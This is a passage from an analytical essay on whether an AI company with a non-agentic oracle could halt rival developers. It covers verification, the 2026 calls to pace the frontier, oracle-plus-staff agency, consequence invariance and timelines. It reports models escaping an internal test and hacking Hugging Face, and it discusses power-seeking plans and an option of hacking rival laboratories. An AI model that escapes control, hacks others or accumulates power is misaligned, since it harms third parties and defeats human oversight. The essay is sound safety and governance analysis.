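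The company could also ask the oracle for terms each rival would accept. Suppose a rival thinks it has a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 100, so racing is worth 30 to it. It should prefer a guaranteed share worth 40. But if it sees only a 60% chance that the company will honour the promise once the company is far ahead, the offer is worth 24, and the rival should race. An oracle could find the right share and draft the contract, but a government or a court would have to make the company's promise believable.

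Superhuman research might help most with verification. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Later agreements between the US and the Soviet Union limited missiles, which satellites can count. The New Indian Express points out that satellites cannot measure how fast an AI is improving its successor. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions.

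An oracle might find some trace that distinguishes forbidden training from permitted work, such as a pattern in a building's power use. Even a good test would raise many false alarms, though. Suppose two of 200 data centres are secretly training forbidden models, and a test detects 90% of such training but wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. It would flag about 12 sites, and only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. If the oracle's research reduced the false alarm rate to 0.5%, about 65% would be correct, and inspectors could reasonably visit every flagged site. The parties would have to agree beforehand to let them in.

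The negotiators could also ask the oracle how a member might cheat undetected for less than, say, a billion dollars, and close those gaps in the agreement before signing. The answer would be just as useful to a member that intended to cheat. If every party had its own oracle, inspectors and cheats would both get better, and it is hard to say which would gain more.

The other parties also have no reason to trust an oracle that belongs to one of them. Even if its answers are honest, its owner chooses the questions and decides which answers to pass on. It would be safer for the owner to use it only to propose terms and tests, which every party could then examine with its own experts. Forecasts of whether members will comply are riskier, because a published estimate that the agreement had a 40% chance of lasting a year might well persuade several members to leave before the others do.

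### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short open letter about the automation of AI research. Like Bengio, they described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of that research. The letter is not binding, and it does not call for anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was one reason so many people could sign.

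The signatories disagreed a good deal. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who did not know what form the tools should take. A Google employee considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because they thought a planned approach was better than a panicked response to a crisis. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

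The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The incident was roughly the kind of demonstration Critch had hoped for, although nobody had planned it. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, which shows that a developer will slow down when its own systems frighten it. But such a pause binds only the company that chooses it, and that company can end it whenever it likes.

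Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the incident in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. That is three to six times the company's four-month lead. Amodei proposed three steps:

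1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. The possible agreements range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

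Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. A company can break such public promises, though not without damaging its reputation. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not be enough to stop a dangerous agent. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

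The second step might be illegal if companies took it on their own. Competitors who agree to slow their progress can look like a cartel that restricts output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns of serious problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A more binding contract would look more like what the law forbids, so the developers would probably need the government's help. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar complaint on political grounds, arguing that heavy regulation would crush new companies and benefit established ones like Anthropic. It also questions whether the evaluators would be independent. Developers could use an agreement meant to stop dangerous rivals to stop ordinary competitors, and an oracle's owner would have the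 same temptation.

Donald Trump rejected the slowdown within days, saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." In the Leuven model, that amounts to setting the winner's advantage as high as possible, which leaves the least room for agreement. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given it some grounds, because he wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips while the US slowed down. He may be right that the US would not slow down otherwise, but China would then have to trust a country that is openly trying to increase its lead.

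The voluntary White House accord with AI companies does not change this much, since a company can leave it at any time. The US–China dialogue on AI commits the two governments only to talk, but it may prove more important than the accord, because Amodei's third step and any worldwide version of Bengio's treaty would need a starting point.

So far, the evidence of danger has persuaded many developers but not the governments that would have to bind them. This supports Yudkowsky's pessimism about governments more than Critch's hopes, although a few months is a short time to judge by. Several leaders of AI developers say they would like to slow down if everyone else did, which undermines the common excuse for acting alone that other developers would never agree to stop.

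Amodei thinks regulating all the leading US developers would be the most effective method, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. Amodei's second essay, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five elements that he thinks any effective AI law should contain. He also opposes broad preemption, in which federal law would override state laws. Legislators would have to adopt his proposals before they bound anyone, which may take longer than the company's lead lasts. If they did, and the company and two of its rivals were American, the law would bind all three. The rival abroad could still continue unless its own government agreed to stop it.

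## The case that an oracle and the people who follow it form one agent

If the rival abroad carries on and its government does nothing, the company could go back to its original idea and stop that rival itself, on the oracle's advice. But the company built an oracle to avoid building a powerful agent, and an oracle and a group of people who do what it recommends may together form one. This objection applies even if the advice is excellent.

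Bengio breaks agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. The oracle supplies the intelligence, and the staff supply the other two, which the oracle's design deliberately limits, according to LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*. How much of an agent the pair is depends on how much of each component it has and how closely the staff follow the oracle's answers.

### From forecasts to decisions

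A predictor only produces probabilities, but it takes just one extra rule to turn them into behaviour. The staff list the actions open to them, ask how likely each one is to achieve the goal, and take the action with the highest probability:

a* = argmax<sub>a</sub> P(goal | do(a), context)

The notation do(a) means that someone deliberately carries out action a, which is different from learning that a has happened. Firms that receive a buyout offer may often close soon afterwards, perhaps because buyers tend to approach firms that are already failing. In that case P(closure | offer) is high, but P(closure | do(offer)) may be low, and a company deciding whether to make an offer needs the second probability. The 2026 predictor must answer such questions because Bengio and colleagues also want it to forecast the harm a proposed action would cause.

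Suppose the oracle gives a 0.62 chance that the nearest rival would halt in return for a share in the oracle, a 0.35 chance that it would halt after an export ban, and a 0.71 chance that hacking would wreck its project. The company has decided to take whichever option has the highest probability, so it chooses hacking. That preference comes from the company and not from the oracle, which would give the same 0.71 to a journalist or to the rival's own security team.

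Bengio accepts that this works. He told Wiblin in April 2026 that one can get a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by asking an honest predictor about actions and goals. In his version, the user asks for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the safety goal is that nobody dies and nobody retaliates, the three probabilities might become 0.58 for the share, 0.33 for the ban and 0.15 for hacking, and the company would offer the share. Adding the safety goal greatly changes how the pair behaves without changing the oracle's beliefs.

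The pair also becomes more powerful as it considers more candidates. Staff might write ten plans by hand, while software could generate a million. The best of a million plans will usually be better than the best of ten, but a larger search is also more likely to find the oracle's mistakes. Suppose the oracle is badly overconfident about one plan in 10,000. People who ask about ten plans have a 0.1% chance of encountering such a mistake. People who ask about a million will encounter about a hundred, and will tend to choose one of those plans because they are looking for high estimates. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions. The company could therefore choose a terrible plan even if the oracle is honest and nearly always right.

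### Plans too long to write down

The company could limit the oracle's influence by asking for an *open-loop plan*, which the oracle writes in full and people carry out without consulting it again. Lawyers and outside experts could read the whole plan before anyone acted on it. The alternative is *closed-loop use*, in which people report the result of each step to the oracle and ask for the next one.

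Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that open-loop plans are not really available for hard tasks. The world is large and chaotic, so a complete plan would need a branch for every way that events might turn out. Surprising results also often call for new concepts, and an oracle that wrote everything in advance would have to work out the right concepts for thousands of surprises that never happen. Even in chess, no program can print a full set of moves before the game begins. According to Soares, an oracle asked for a hard plan can respond in only four ways:

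1. It reports that it has found no plan.
2. It runs out of memory and time.
3. It produces a plan that involves running a reasoner in real time, meaning some system that thinks about events as they happen and decides what to do.
4. It asks for live observations and returns one small action at a time, which people will probably not be able to interpret.

An oracle that finds no plan or runs out of time is practically useless. If the plan relies on a reasoner, people have to make sure the reasoner is safe, which is the problem they built the oracle to avoid. If the oracle needs live observations, Soares thinks calling it an oracle merely reassures people who should be worried.

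If a campaign against the rivals has 20 steps with three possible results each, there are 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, paths through it. Checking them all at one per second would take 110 years. In closed-loop use, the same campaign takes 20 consultations, because the oracle has to consider only results that have occurred. With four months left, the staff would surely keep consulting the oracle.

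Some campaigns need fewer instructions than this count suggests. If the right next step depends only on the latest result, the oracle needs just 58 instructions, one for the first step and three for each of the other 19. For example, "if this supplier refuses, try that one" may work whatever happened before. But rivals remember what the company did last month, so instructions that ignore history would often be bad.

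The oracle could also look for steps with predictable results. If each step turns out as expected 90% of the time, a single list of 20 instructions goes as planned only 12% of the time, but at 98% per step it does so 67% of the time. People who disagreed with Soares suggested that, in chess, an oracle might similarly find sequences in which an opponent's replies are nearly forced, or habits in one expert's play that a beginner with a written list could exploit. They admitted that this would stop working if the expert found out and deliberately played odd moves. A rival that got hold of the company's list could also deliberately act in ways the oracle didn't expect.

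Soares concedes that his argument may not apply to every impressive task. For example, people might be able to cure cancer with an enormous amount of fast trial and error. But he knows of no pivotal act that looks that easy.

He imagines the reasoner in the third kind of response as an AI, but it could be a person. The oracle might tell the company to hire a particular negotiator, explain to her what the rival's owners are afraid of, and let her run the talks. Armies and businesses plan this way all the time, and it doesn't require inventing a new kind of mind. But she can respond to surprises only as well as a human can, and the rivals employ good negotiators too. The company starts with all the oracle's knowledge, but that knowledge becomes less useful as events move away from the forecast. So the staff would be most tempted to consult the oracle again when the plan was going badly.

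Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 how bad actors could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, such as building a dangerous new weapon, and continuously feeding it the observations that follow from each action. They warned that this could lead to a loss of human control if society lacks proper safeguards. Their measures against emerging agency include a ban on "persistent internal or external recurrence". The oracle keeps no memory between questions, but an employee who pastes the project log into each new question seems to provide external recurrence by hand.

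### Does acting on the answers make an agent?

In an online discussion of Scientist AI, people debated a very strong version of the objection, which says that either nobody acts on an oracle's answers or the oracle is as much an agent as any other system. A defender of Scientist AI thought this was clearly false. Powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them, so those outputs have to depend on how people will respond. An oracle's answers depend on what is true, so people who respond differently will get different outcomes.

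Imagine that the staff have decided to do the opposite of whatever they hear. They ask which of two plans is more likely to stop the rivals if someone carries it out. An agent that wanted the rivals stopped, and knew about the staff's decision, would name the worse plan. An honest oracle names the better plan, and the staff carry out the worse one. (The defender set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where the true answer does depend on how people react to it.)

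Another participant pointed out that most people would use the answers in very obvious ways, such as asking what code to put into a robot and then putting it in. The defender agreed that connecting an oracle to the world in a feedback loop could easily produce dangerous agency, but found a written plan much less worrying. The other participant thought a written plan was plausibly, but not certainly, less worrying.

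The defender is right about the oracle, but the company and the oracle together do much worse on the same test. Suppose a regulator stops the company from buying a chip supplier at step five. In closed-loop use, the staff report this to the oracle, which identifies the best remaining way to stop the rivals. If the regulator blocks that too, they ask again. The pair keeps changing its behaviour to reach the same outcome, which is what the defender found worrying about agents. With an open-loop plan, the regulator's first block might end the campaign, unless the oracle had included a branch for this case. A company with a fixed plan is therefore much less of an agent than one that consults its oracle after every step.

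The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that organisations can be agents in their own right. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has motives about how things should be, and acts on its environment when the two don't match. A crowd waiting for a train doesn't meet these conditions, but a company can if its board and procedures give it reasonably consistent views and goals and it acts on them. By this standard, the company was probably an agent before it built the oracle. The oracle makes the company's picture of the world far more accurate, so the objection is about adding a great deal of intelligence to an existing agent.

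List and Pettit are especially interested in groups whose decisions differ from what their members think. Suppose the company's three directors have agreed to act against a rival only if the rival's AI is dangerous, the plan would stop the rival, and the plan would not start a war. Each director doubts a different one of these claims. If the board votes on each claim separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the company goes ahead with a plan that all three directors oppose.

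An oracle could make it more common for a board to adopt a plan that no director wants. If the board has fixed its goal and agreed to accept the oracle's probabilities, its decision follows from them. The directors could guard against this by also voting on the plan as a whole, but they would then sometimes reject a plan after accepting every reason for it.

A looser arrangement would not form an agent of this kind. If the oracle published its forecasts, and governments, firms and newspapers all used them for their own purposes, nothing would keep them working towards one goal. A coalition of states sharing an oracle would be somewhere in between, depending on how firmly it bound its members.

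The company is also less dangerous than an AI agent in some respects. Bengio and colleagues trace some of the danger of AI agents to their high communication bandwidth and their ability to run many copies of themselves in parallel, and the company's staff have neither advantage. But an employee who only copies the oracle's next instruction into an email adds little except delay, and a company in a race will be tempted to replace her with a script. If it replaces enough employees this way, it will have unintentionally built an ordinary AI agent.

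### What consequence invariance covers

Bengio and colleagues argue mathematically that their predictor is unlikely to be dangerous, and their argument might seem to protect people who follow the predictor's advice as well. It relies on *consequence invariance*, which means that training rewards the system only for the explanatory power of its hypotheses and never for the real-world consequences of its answers (LawZero, 2026).

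The formal definition considers all the ways of reshuffling possible futures that leave the past alone and preserve every prior probability. If σ is such a reshuffling, a predictor Q is consequence-invariant when

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every σ and every question about an outcome y given circumstances x. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely on the evidence, the predictor cannot favour one of them. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian answer, which is the target of training, has this property. A real predictor almost certainly lacks it when training begins, so they require it only of the training process.

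Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. People react to the published forecast so that if it gives an upward move any probability between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the true probability. A scheming predictor could move the number to 5 by publishing high probabilities of an upward move whenever the number was below 5 and low ones whenever it was above. But the set-up is symmetrical around 0, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives an upward move a probability of 0.6 at position 3 has to give it 0.4 at position −3. Steering towards 5 needs a high probability at both positions, which the symmetry rules out. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor could still steer towards 0, since a pull towards the centre is symmetrical.

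The same example shows how people could steer with a perfectly honest predictor. Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is accurate once someone publishes it, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to a *scaffold*, separate software that has to follow explicit, audited criteria. Suppose the company writes those criteria and wants the number to reach 5. It publishes 0.75 whenever the number is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above. By choosing among accurate forecasts in this way, the company makes the number rise by an average of 0.5 per step and reach 5 in about ten steps. It might do the same with forecasts of how many of a rival's engineers will resign, if the engineers read them.

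The main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If untrained predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Nobody can compute R or C in practice.

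Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They warn that these figures are only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

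This reasoning is weaker if people base many actions on a few answers. By the same rough method, a 20-step campaign with one safety check per step gives a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup>, which is still negligible, but a single plan with one check gives 1 in 100. The more the company does based on one answer, the fewer errors it takes to cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, and an open-loop plan to disable three AI laboratories might well not meet that condition.

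Asking for one step at a time causes a different problem, because the guardrail checks each answer separately. Suppose it withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of a war by 0.2 or more. If their effects add up, twenty answers just below this limit could raise the log-odds by almost 4, which would take the probability of war from 1% to about 35%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers may have a large combined effect, and they set a separate limit for the whole sequence. Whoever deploys the system still has to show that the small steps stay within that limit.

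Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a similar problem with oracles that are allowed to give only very short answers. Even if people think any five-bit message is safe, the ten-bit message they get by combining two oracles' answers may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that the oracles would collude, or that a single oracle would pursue a goal across many questions. An honest predictor does neither, but the company's staff pursue one goal across many questions.

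The company could also undo consequence invariance without noticing. Suppose it trains two versions of its oracle, uses both in the campaign, and keeps the version whose advice worked better. It has then selected a predictor for its effects on the world, which the requirement forbids. Bengio and colleagues allow later training data to include the results of past advice as ordinary observations, but they don't allow developers to use those results to choose which predictor to keep. People in a race could easily break this rule, because keeping the adviser whose advice works seems like common sense.

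So the guarantee covers the oracle, but not the oracle together with the people who use it. Bengio and colleagues note that a system can be agentic even if the predictor inside it is not, and they do not claim to have shown that agentic systems built on the predictor are safe. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics could provide guarantees for an agent if its designers modified the training. In July 2026, LawZero described such extensions as current research. Even if that research succeeds, it will apply to how people train a machine and will not change the goals of the company's directors.

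### Which dangers the pair inherits

A powerful AI agent might be dangerous because it has hidden goals of its own, because it skillfully pursues a goal that people specified badly, or because the people in charge misuse it. The company and its oracle together pose some of these dangers but not others.

If the oracle is honest, the pair made up of the oracle and its directors is largely free of hidden AI goals. This is a large advantage over the rivals' agents, because Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that acquire goals nobody intended and then protect themselves. If the directors lose interest in stopping the rivals, the oracle will not carry on without them or resist being switched off.

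Badly specified goals are still a problem. Suppose the company defines success as "none of the three rivals announces a new agent within two years". The plan most likely to succeed might be to frighten the rivals into continuing in secret, which would achieve the stated goal and leave everyone worse off. Bengio and colleagues compare specifying goals to writing laws without loopholes, and warn that a powerful optimiser can turn a small ambiguity into a disaster. An honest oracle would at least reveal the secret projects if anyone asked about them, whereas an AI agent with the same goal might hide them.

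A company that follows an oracle's advice may also pursue some of the intermediate goals that make AI agents dangerous. Researchers expect such agents to seek resources and avoid being shut down because both help with almost any final goal, including a company's. If the staff ask whether their plan is more likely to work once they have gained influence over the regulator that could close them down, an honest oracle will often have to answer yes. Soares similarly expects that if someone ranked all possible plans for curing cancer by how likely they were to work, most of the promising ones would involve acquiring resources. A company that always follows the most promising plan may therefore gain a great deal of power, even though the oracle has no desire for it.

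A pause for human approval could interrupt this if the people approving each step are willing to accept a lower chance of success. If they have promised to take the plan most likely to succeed, their approval changes nothing. The company could instead set limits in advance, such as refusing any plan that requires it to control a regulator, and then choose the best remaining plan. It would still have to foresee which kinds of power it should refuse.

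Misuse by the people in charge is probably the most serious of the three dangers for the pair, and Bengio's guarantee does not cover it. A guardrail could help, since one of the harms that Bengio and colleagues suggest specifying is an excessive concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor. A company that permanently stopped all its rivals would very likely meet this description, so the guardrail might block the company's plan as well as a would-be dictator's. People who controlled the guardrail could also remove the rule.

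Ideally, the oracle would help people with good intentions and be useless to everyone else. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) examined whether this is possible in games where an attacker gains exactly what a defender loses. Both can get the same advice because the AI cannot tell them apart. The researchers proved that, in almost all games of a standard type, an AI that always tells the defender enough to find her best strategy also tells the attacker enough to find his. This is because knowing one side's best strategy makes the other's much easier to calculate. The proof assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender.

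Mattsson and colleagues give a simpler example in which a treasure is hidden in one of two places, and players who search the same place split whatever they find. If nobody knows where the treasure is, each player expects to get half of it. If only the defender knows, she expects three quarters, because the attacker guesses wrong half the time. If both know, she expects half again. They also found games in which the AI can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing part of what it knows, so the conflict does not arise in every game.

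The company can keep its oracle private, so its rivals would not automatically see the advice. But the oracle may be unable to tell whether the person asking how to disable three AI laboratories wants to prevent a catastrophe or to rule the world afterwards, and much of its answer would be the same either way. A director who was sincere at the start might also decide, once the rivals were gone, that giving up the oracle would be irresponsible. Employees who disagreed could resign, but the oracle would work just as well for whoever replaced them.

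## How fast institutions can act, and how much time they have

Whether or not the company and its oracle form an agent, they have to stop the nearest rival before it finishes its own. The staff have to ask the oracle for a plan, check it, decide whether to follow it, build or buy what it needs, and then act. If L is the lead, the plan can succeed only if

t<sub>ask</sub> + t<sub>check</sub> + t<sub>decide</sub> + t<sub>build</sub> + t<sub>act</sub> < L

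The last stage ends when the rivals have stopped, which may be some time after the company's final action. For example, a court order against a rival has no effect until somebody enforces it.

A four-month lead is about 17 weeks. If the staff spend one week asking the oracle, three checking its answer, three deciding, twelve building and two acting, they need 21 weeks, so they would finish about a month too late even if nothing went wrong. They could save time by overlapping the stages, for instance by ordering parts before the board approves the plan, though the company would lose that money if the board refused.

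Nobody knows exactly how long a plan will take or how long the company's lead will last, so the company needs some time to spare. Suppose it expects the plan to take three months and the lead to last four, but each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 months. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the company has only about a 68% chance of finishing in time. The lead also lasts only until the fastest rival catches up. If each of the three rivals has an independent 80% chance of needing more than four months, there is only a 51% chance that all three will.

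### Estimating the lead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, scores 153.5.

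Another index shows a similar gap. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, still behind the best closed model, which had by then reached 60.

Among the leaders, first place changes hands faster. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year after March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median time in first place was about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because the next model to take first place may also be its own.

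The gap between countries may be a better guide for the rival abroad. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The company's four-month lead is therefore realistic against a developer of open-weight models and rather short against a typical Chinese developer, but it looks long against another leading American developer. Gaps of four and seven months fall within Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years, but a gap of seven weeks is shorter than anything he considered likely.

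All of these figures are rough proxies for the lead that matters, partly because the gap depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months behind at reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. If the company is mainly afraid of an agent that can hack its way out of a laboratory, it should use the cyber figure, which gives it two or three extra months.

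Developers' models may also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a measured gap of four months could be nearly eight. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside providers whose versions perform worse than the originals.

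The scores are also noisy. Epoch's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, almost 11 points. The best models have been improving by about 15 points a year, so the interval covers nearly nine months of progress. Some of the error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison of two, but a company should not plan around a difference of a few weeks.

Benchmark comparisons also date models by their release, so they miss models that developers have not released. A rival that seems four months behind might have a much better system running in its own data centre, and the company's oracle would not appear on the index either if the company kept it private. Keeping it private might lengthen the lead, since rivals could not study its answers and train their own models on them.

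The biggest difficulty is that a rival's agent might be able to cause a catastrophe even if it is less capable than the oracle. If so, the company could be far ahead on every benchmark and have almost no time left. If causing a catastrophe takes considerably more ability than any rival's system yet has, the company may have years. An index of general capability cannot show how much ability is needed, but the staff could ask the oracle.

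### What an oracle cannot speed up

Even if the lead is four months, much of the work may depend on things that better advice doesn't affect. In a comment under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, an engineer argued that time and resources, rather than intelligence, limit pivotal acts. In the engineer's experience of hardware and software projects, coming up with a solution was "probably less than 1% of the total engineering effort". The rest was building it, finding out why it failed and fixing it, over and over.

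The engineer gave some typical delays. Standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in bulk before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some took a year or more during it. A chip factory that already has the right machines needs about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. If the first version of a machine fails because of a bad component, a replacement part may take another 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. One order of parts would use up most of the company's 17 weeks, and a second would put it well past the deadline.

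Raising money can also be slow. The first step of the confined-oracle plan from 2022 was to make $100 billion. The engineer thought an AI could fairly easily make money on the stock market, and cited as a precedent the Medallion Fund, a hedge fund that returned about 70% a year from 1994 to 2014. At that rate, $1 billion takes almost nine years to become $100 billion, and grows by only 19% in four months. An oracle might far outperform the fund, but a company that needs billions this quarter would probably do better to borrow them.

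*Amdahl's law* makes the engineer's argument more precise. It is named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation is of limited use if the rest stays slow. For the company's plan,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that the oracle speeds up and s is how many times faster it makes that share. If p is 1%, even instant thinking makes the project only 1.01 times as fast, and a 24-month project finishes about a week early. To fit 24 months into four, the company needs a speed-up of six. That requires p to be at least 83% if the oracle's share takes no time at all, and 93% if the oracle makes it ten times faster.

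However, the engineer's 1% is a share of effort, while p is a share of time. If three people spend six months on a design and a thousand people then spend 18 months building it, the design accounts for about 0.1% of the labour but a quarter of the time. An oracle that produced the design immediately would save six months, which is much more than 1% of the time, but the project would still take 18 months.

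Good advice can also prevent failed attempts, which raises p a great deal. Suppose the 24 months consist of six rounds, each with one month of design followed by three months of ordering parts, assembling them and testing the result, and only the sixth version works. If the oracle immediately supplies a design that works first time, only the last three months remain, so p is 21/24, or 88%. Suppliers deliver no faster, but the company orders parts once instead of six times.

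The engineer anticipated part of this reply and doubted that anything complicated would work first time. Contractors can wire a perfect design wrongly, and the company then has to find the fault. Where several theories fit everything that is known, only an experiment can decide between them. In the example, one failure brings the total to six months, which is too late. A machine with 50 components, each with an independent 99% chance of being right first time, has a 61% chance of working first time. But an honest oracle could tell the staff which components it was least sure about, so that they could order spares.

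Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed project, but the staff can ask for a different one. The company could tell the oracle to consider only plans that need no new hardware, such as buying a supplier, exploiting a flaw in a rival's software or publishing evidence that would alarm a rival's government. The engineer was mostly thinking of tiny robots that would melt chip factories, and of the factories needed to make them. When another commenter suggested that such robots could copy themselves from cheap ingredients, as living things do, the engineer answered that somebody would still have to build the first one.

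Manufacturing delays are a strong objection to plans that depend on inventing machines, but a weak one to plans that use only information, contracts or software. Those plans still face delays caused by people. For example, a large merger in the United States usually has to wait at least 30 days for antitrust review. Even if the whole plan is to buy a supplier, that wait would take up a quarter of the lead, and the regulator may ask for more time.

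### Three long projects

Real programmes give some idea of how long urgent work takes when people are trying hard.

| Project | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US Army sets it up, August 1942 | First nuclear test, July 1945 | 35 months |
| Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine | Scientists publish the virus's genome, January 2020 | US regulator authorises the vaccine, December 2020 | 11 months |
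| EU AI Act | European Commission proposes it, April 2021 | Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 63 months |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the closest of the three to a pivotal act. The US government worked quickly and in secret to get a decisive capability before its enemy did. But the project was meant to build a weapon, not to stop Germany's programme, and it had the resources of a country at war.

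Better advice would have saved the Manhattan Project a lot of trouble. In 1944 its physicists found that the simpler of their two bomb designs would not work with plutonium from their reactors, and they had to reorganise the Los Alamos laboratory around the harder one. An oracle could have warned them on the first day, but a finished design would still have had to wait for plutonium, because the first large reactor at Hanford, where it was made, did not start until September 1944. An oracle might have saved more time by telling the Americans which uranium enrichment method to concentrate on, since they built plants for three without knowing which would work best.

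Moderna finished designing its vaccine about two days after the virus's genome was published. That is 0.6% of the 11 months, close to the engineer's estimate, though the design relied on years of earlier research. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and trials took up most of the remaining time. In the largest trial, researchers had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. Governments shortened the process by paying for large-scale production before they had the results.

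An oracle could have predicted the results of the trials in January. Regulators would have saved months by accepting the prediction, but only if they had good reason to trust the oracle and the public trusted them. Manufacturing would still have taken time. The engineer recalled that Pfizer was trying to cut the time it took to make a batch of its own vaccine from 15 weeks to eight. The vaccine also had advantages that a plan against rivals would lack. Nearly every government wanted it to succeed, and its maker could work in the open. Rival developers could also fight the plan in court. Eleven months is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one, and it is almost three times the AI company's lead.

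The EU AI Act resembles the approach that Critch and Bengio prefer, because it binds developers through law. Its 63-month timeline is nearly 16 times as long as the company's lead. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Act still only regulates developers, and a law that shut them down would surely meet more resistance.

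But legislators chose some of the delay. The last 24 months were a transition period after the Act entered into force in August 2024, and a frightened parliament could leave that out. An oracle could draft the text and answer a minister's technical questions the same evening. That might greatly shorten the other 39 months, since officials spend a good deal of time on drafts and studies. However, 27 governments and a parliament would still have to agree, which takes time partly because they want different things.

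Institutions that already have the power to act can be much faster. Less than two weeks after a ChatGPT data leak in March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. The order did not affect the training of new models, so it is a poor precedent for stopping a rival. But it suggests that a coalition should agree on emergency powers years before it needs them. Deciding to act would then use up days of the lead instead of most of it, and the coalition would only need evidence from the oracle that the agreed conditions had been met.

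### Response times in 2026

These long projects began when people already knew what they were dealing with, but the company would first have to notice that a rival was close to finishing its agent. The Hugging Face attack gives an idea of how long a well-equipped developer can take to notice what its own agents have done.

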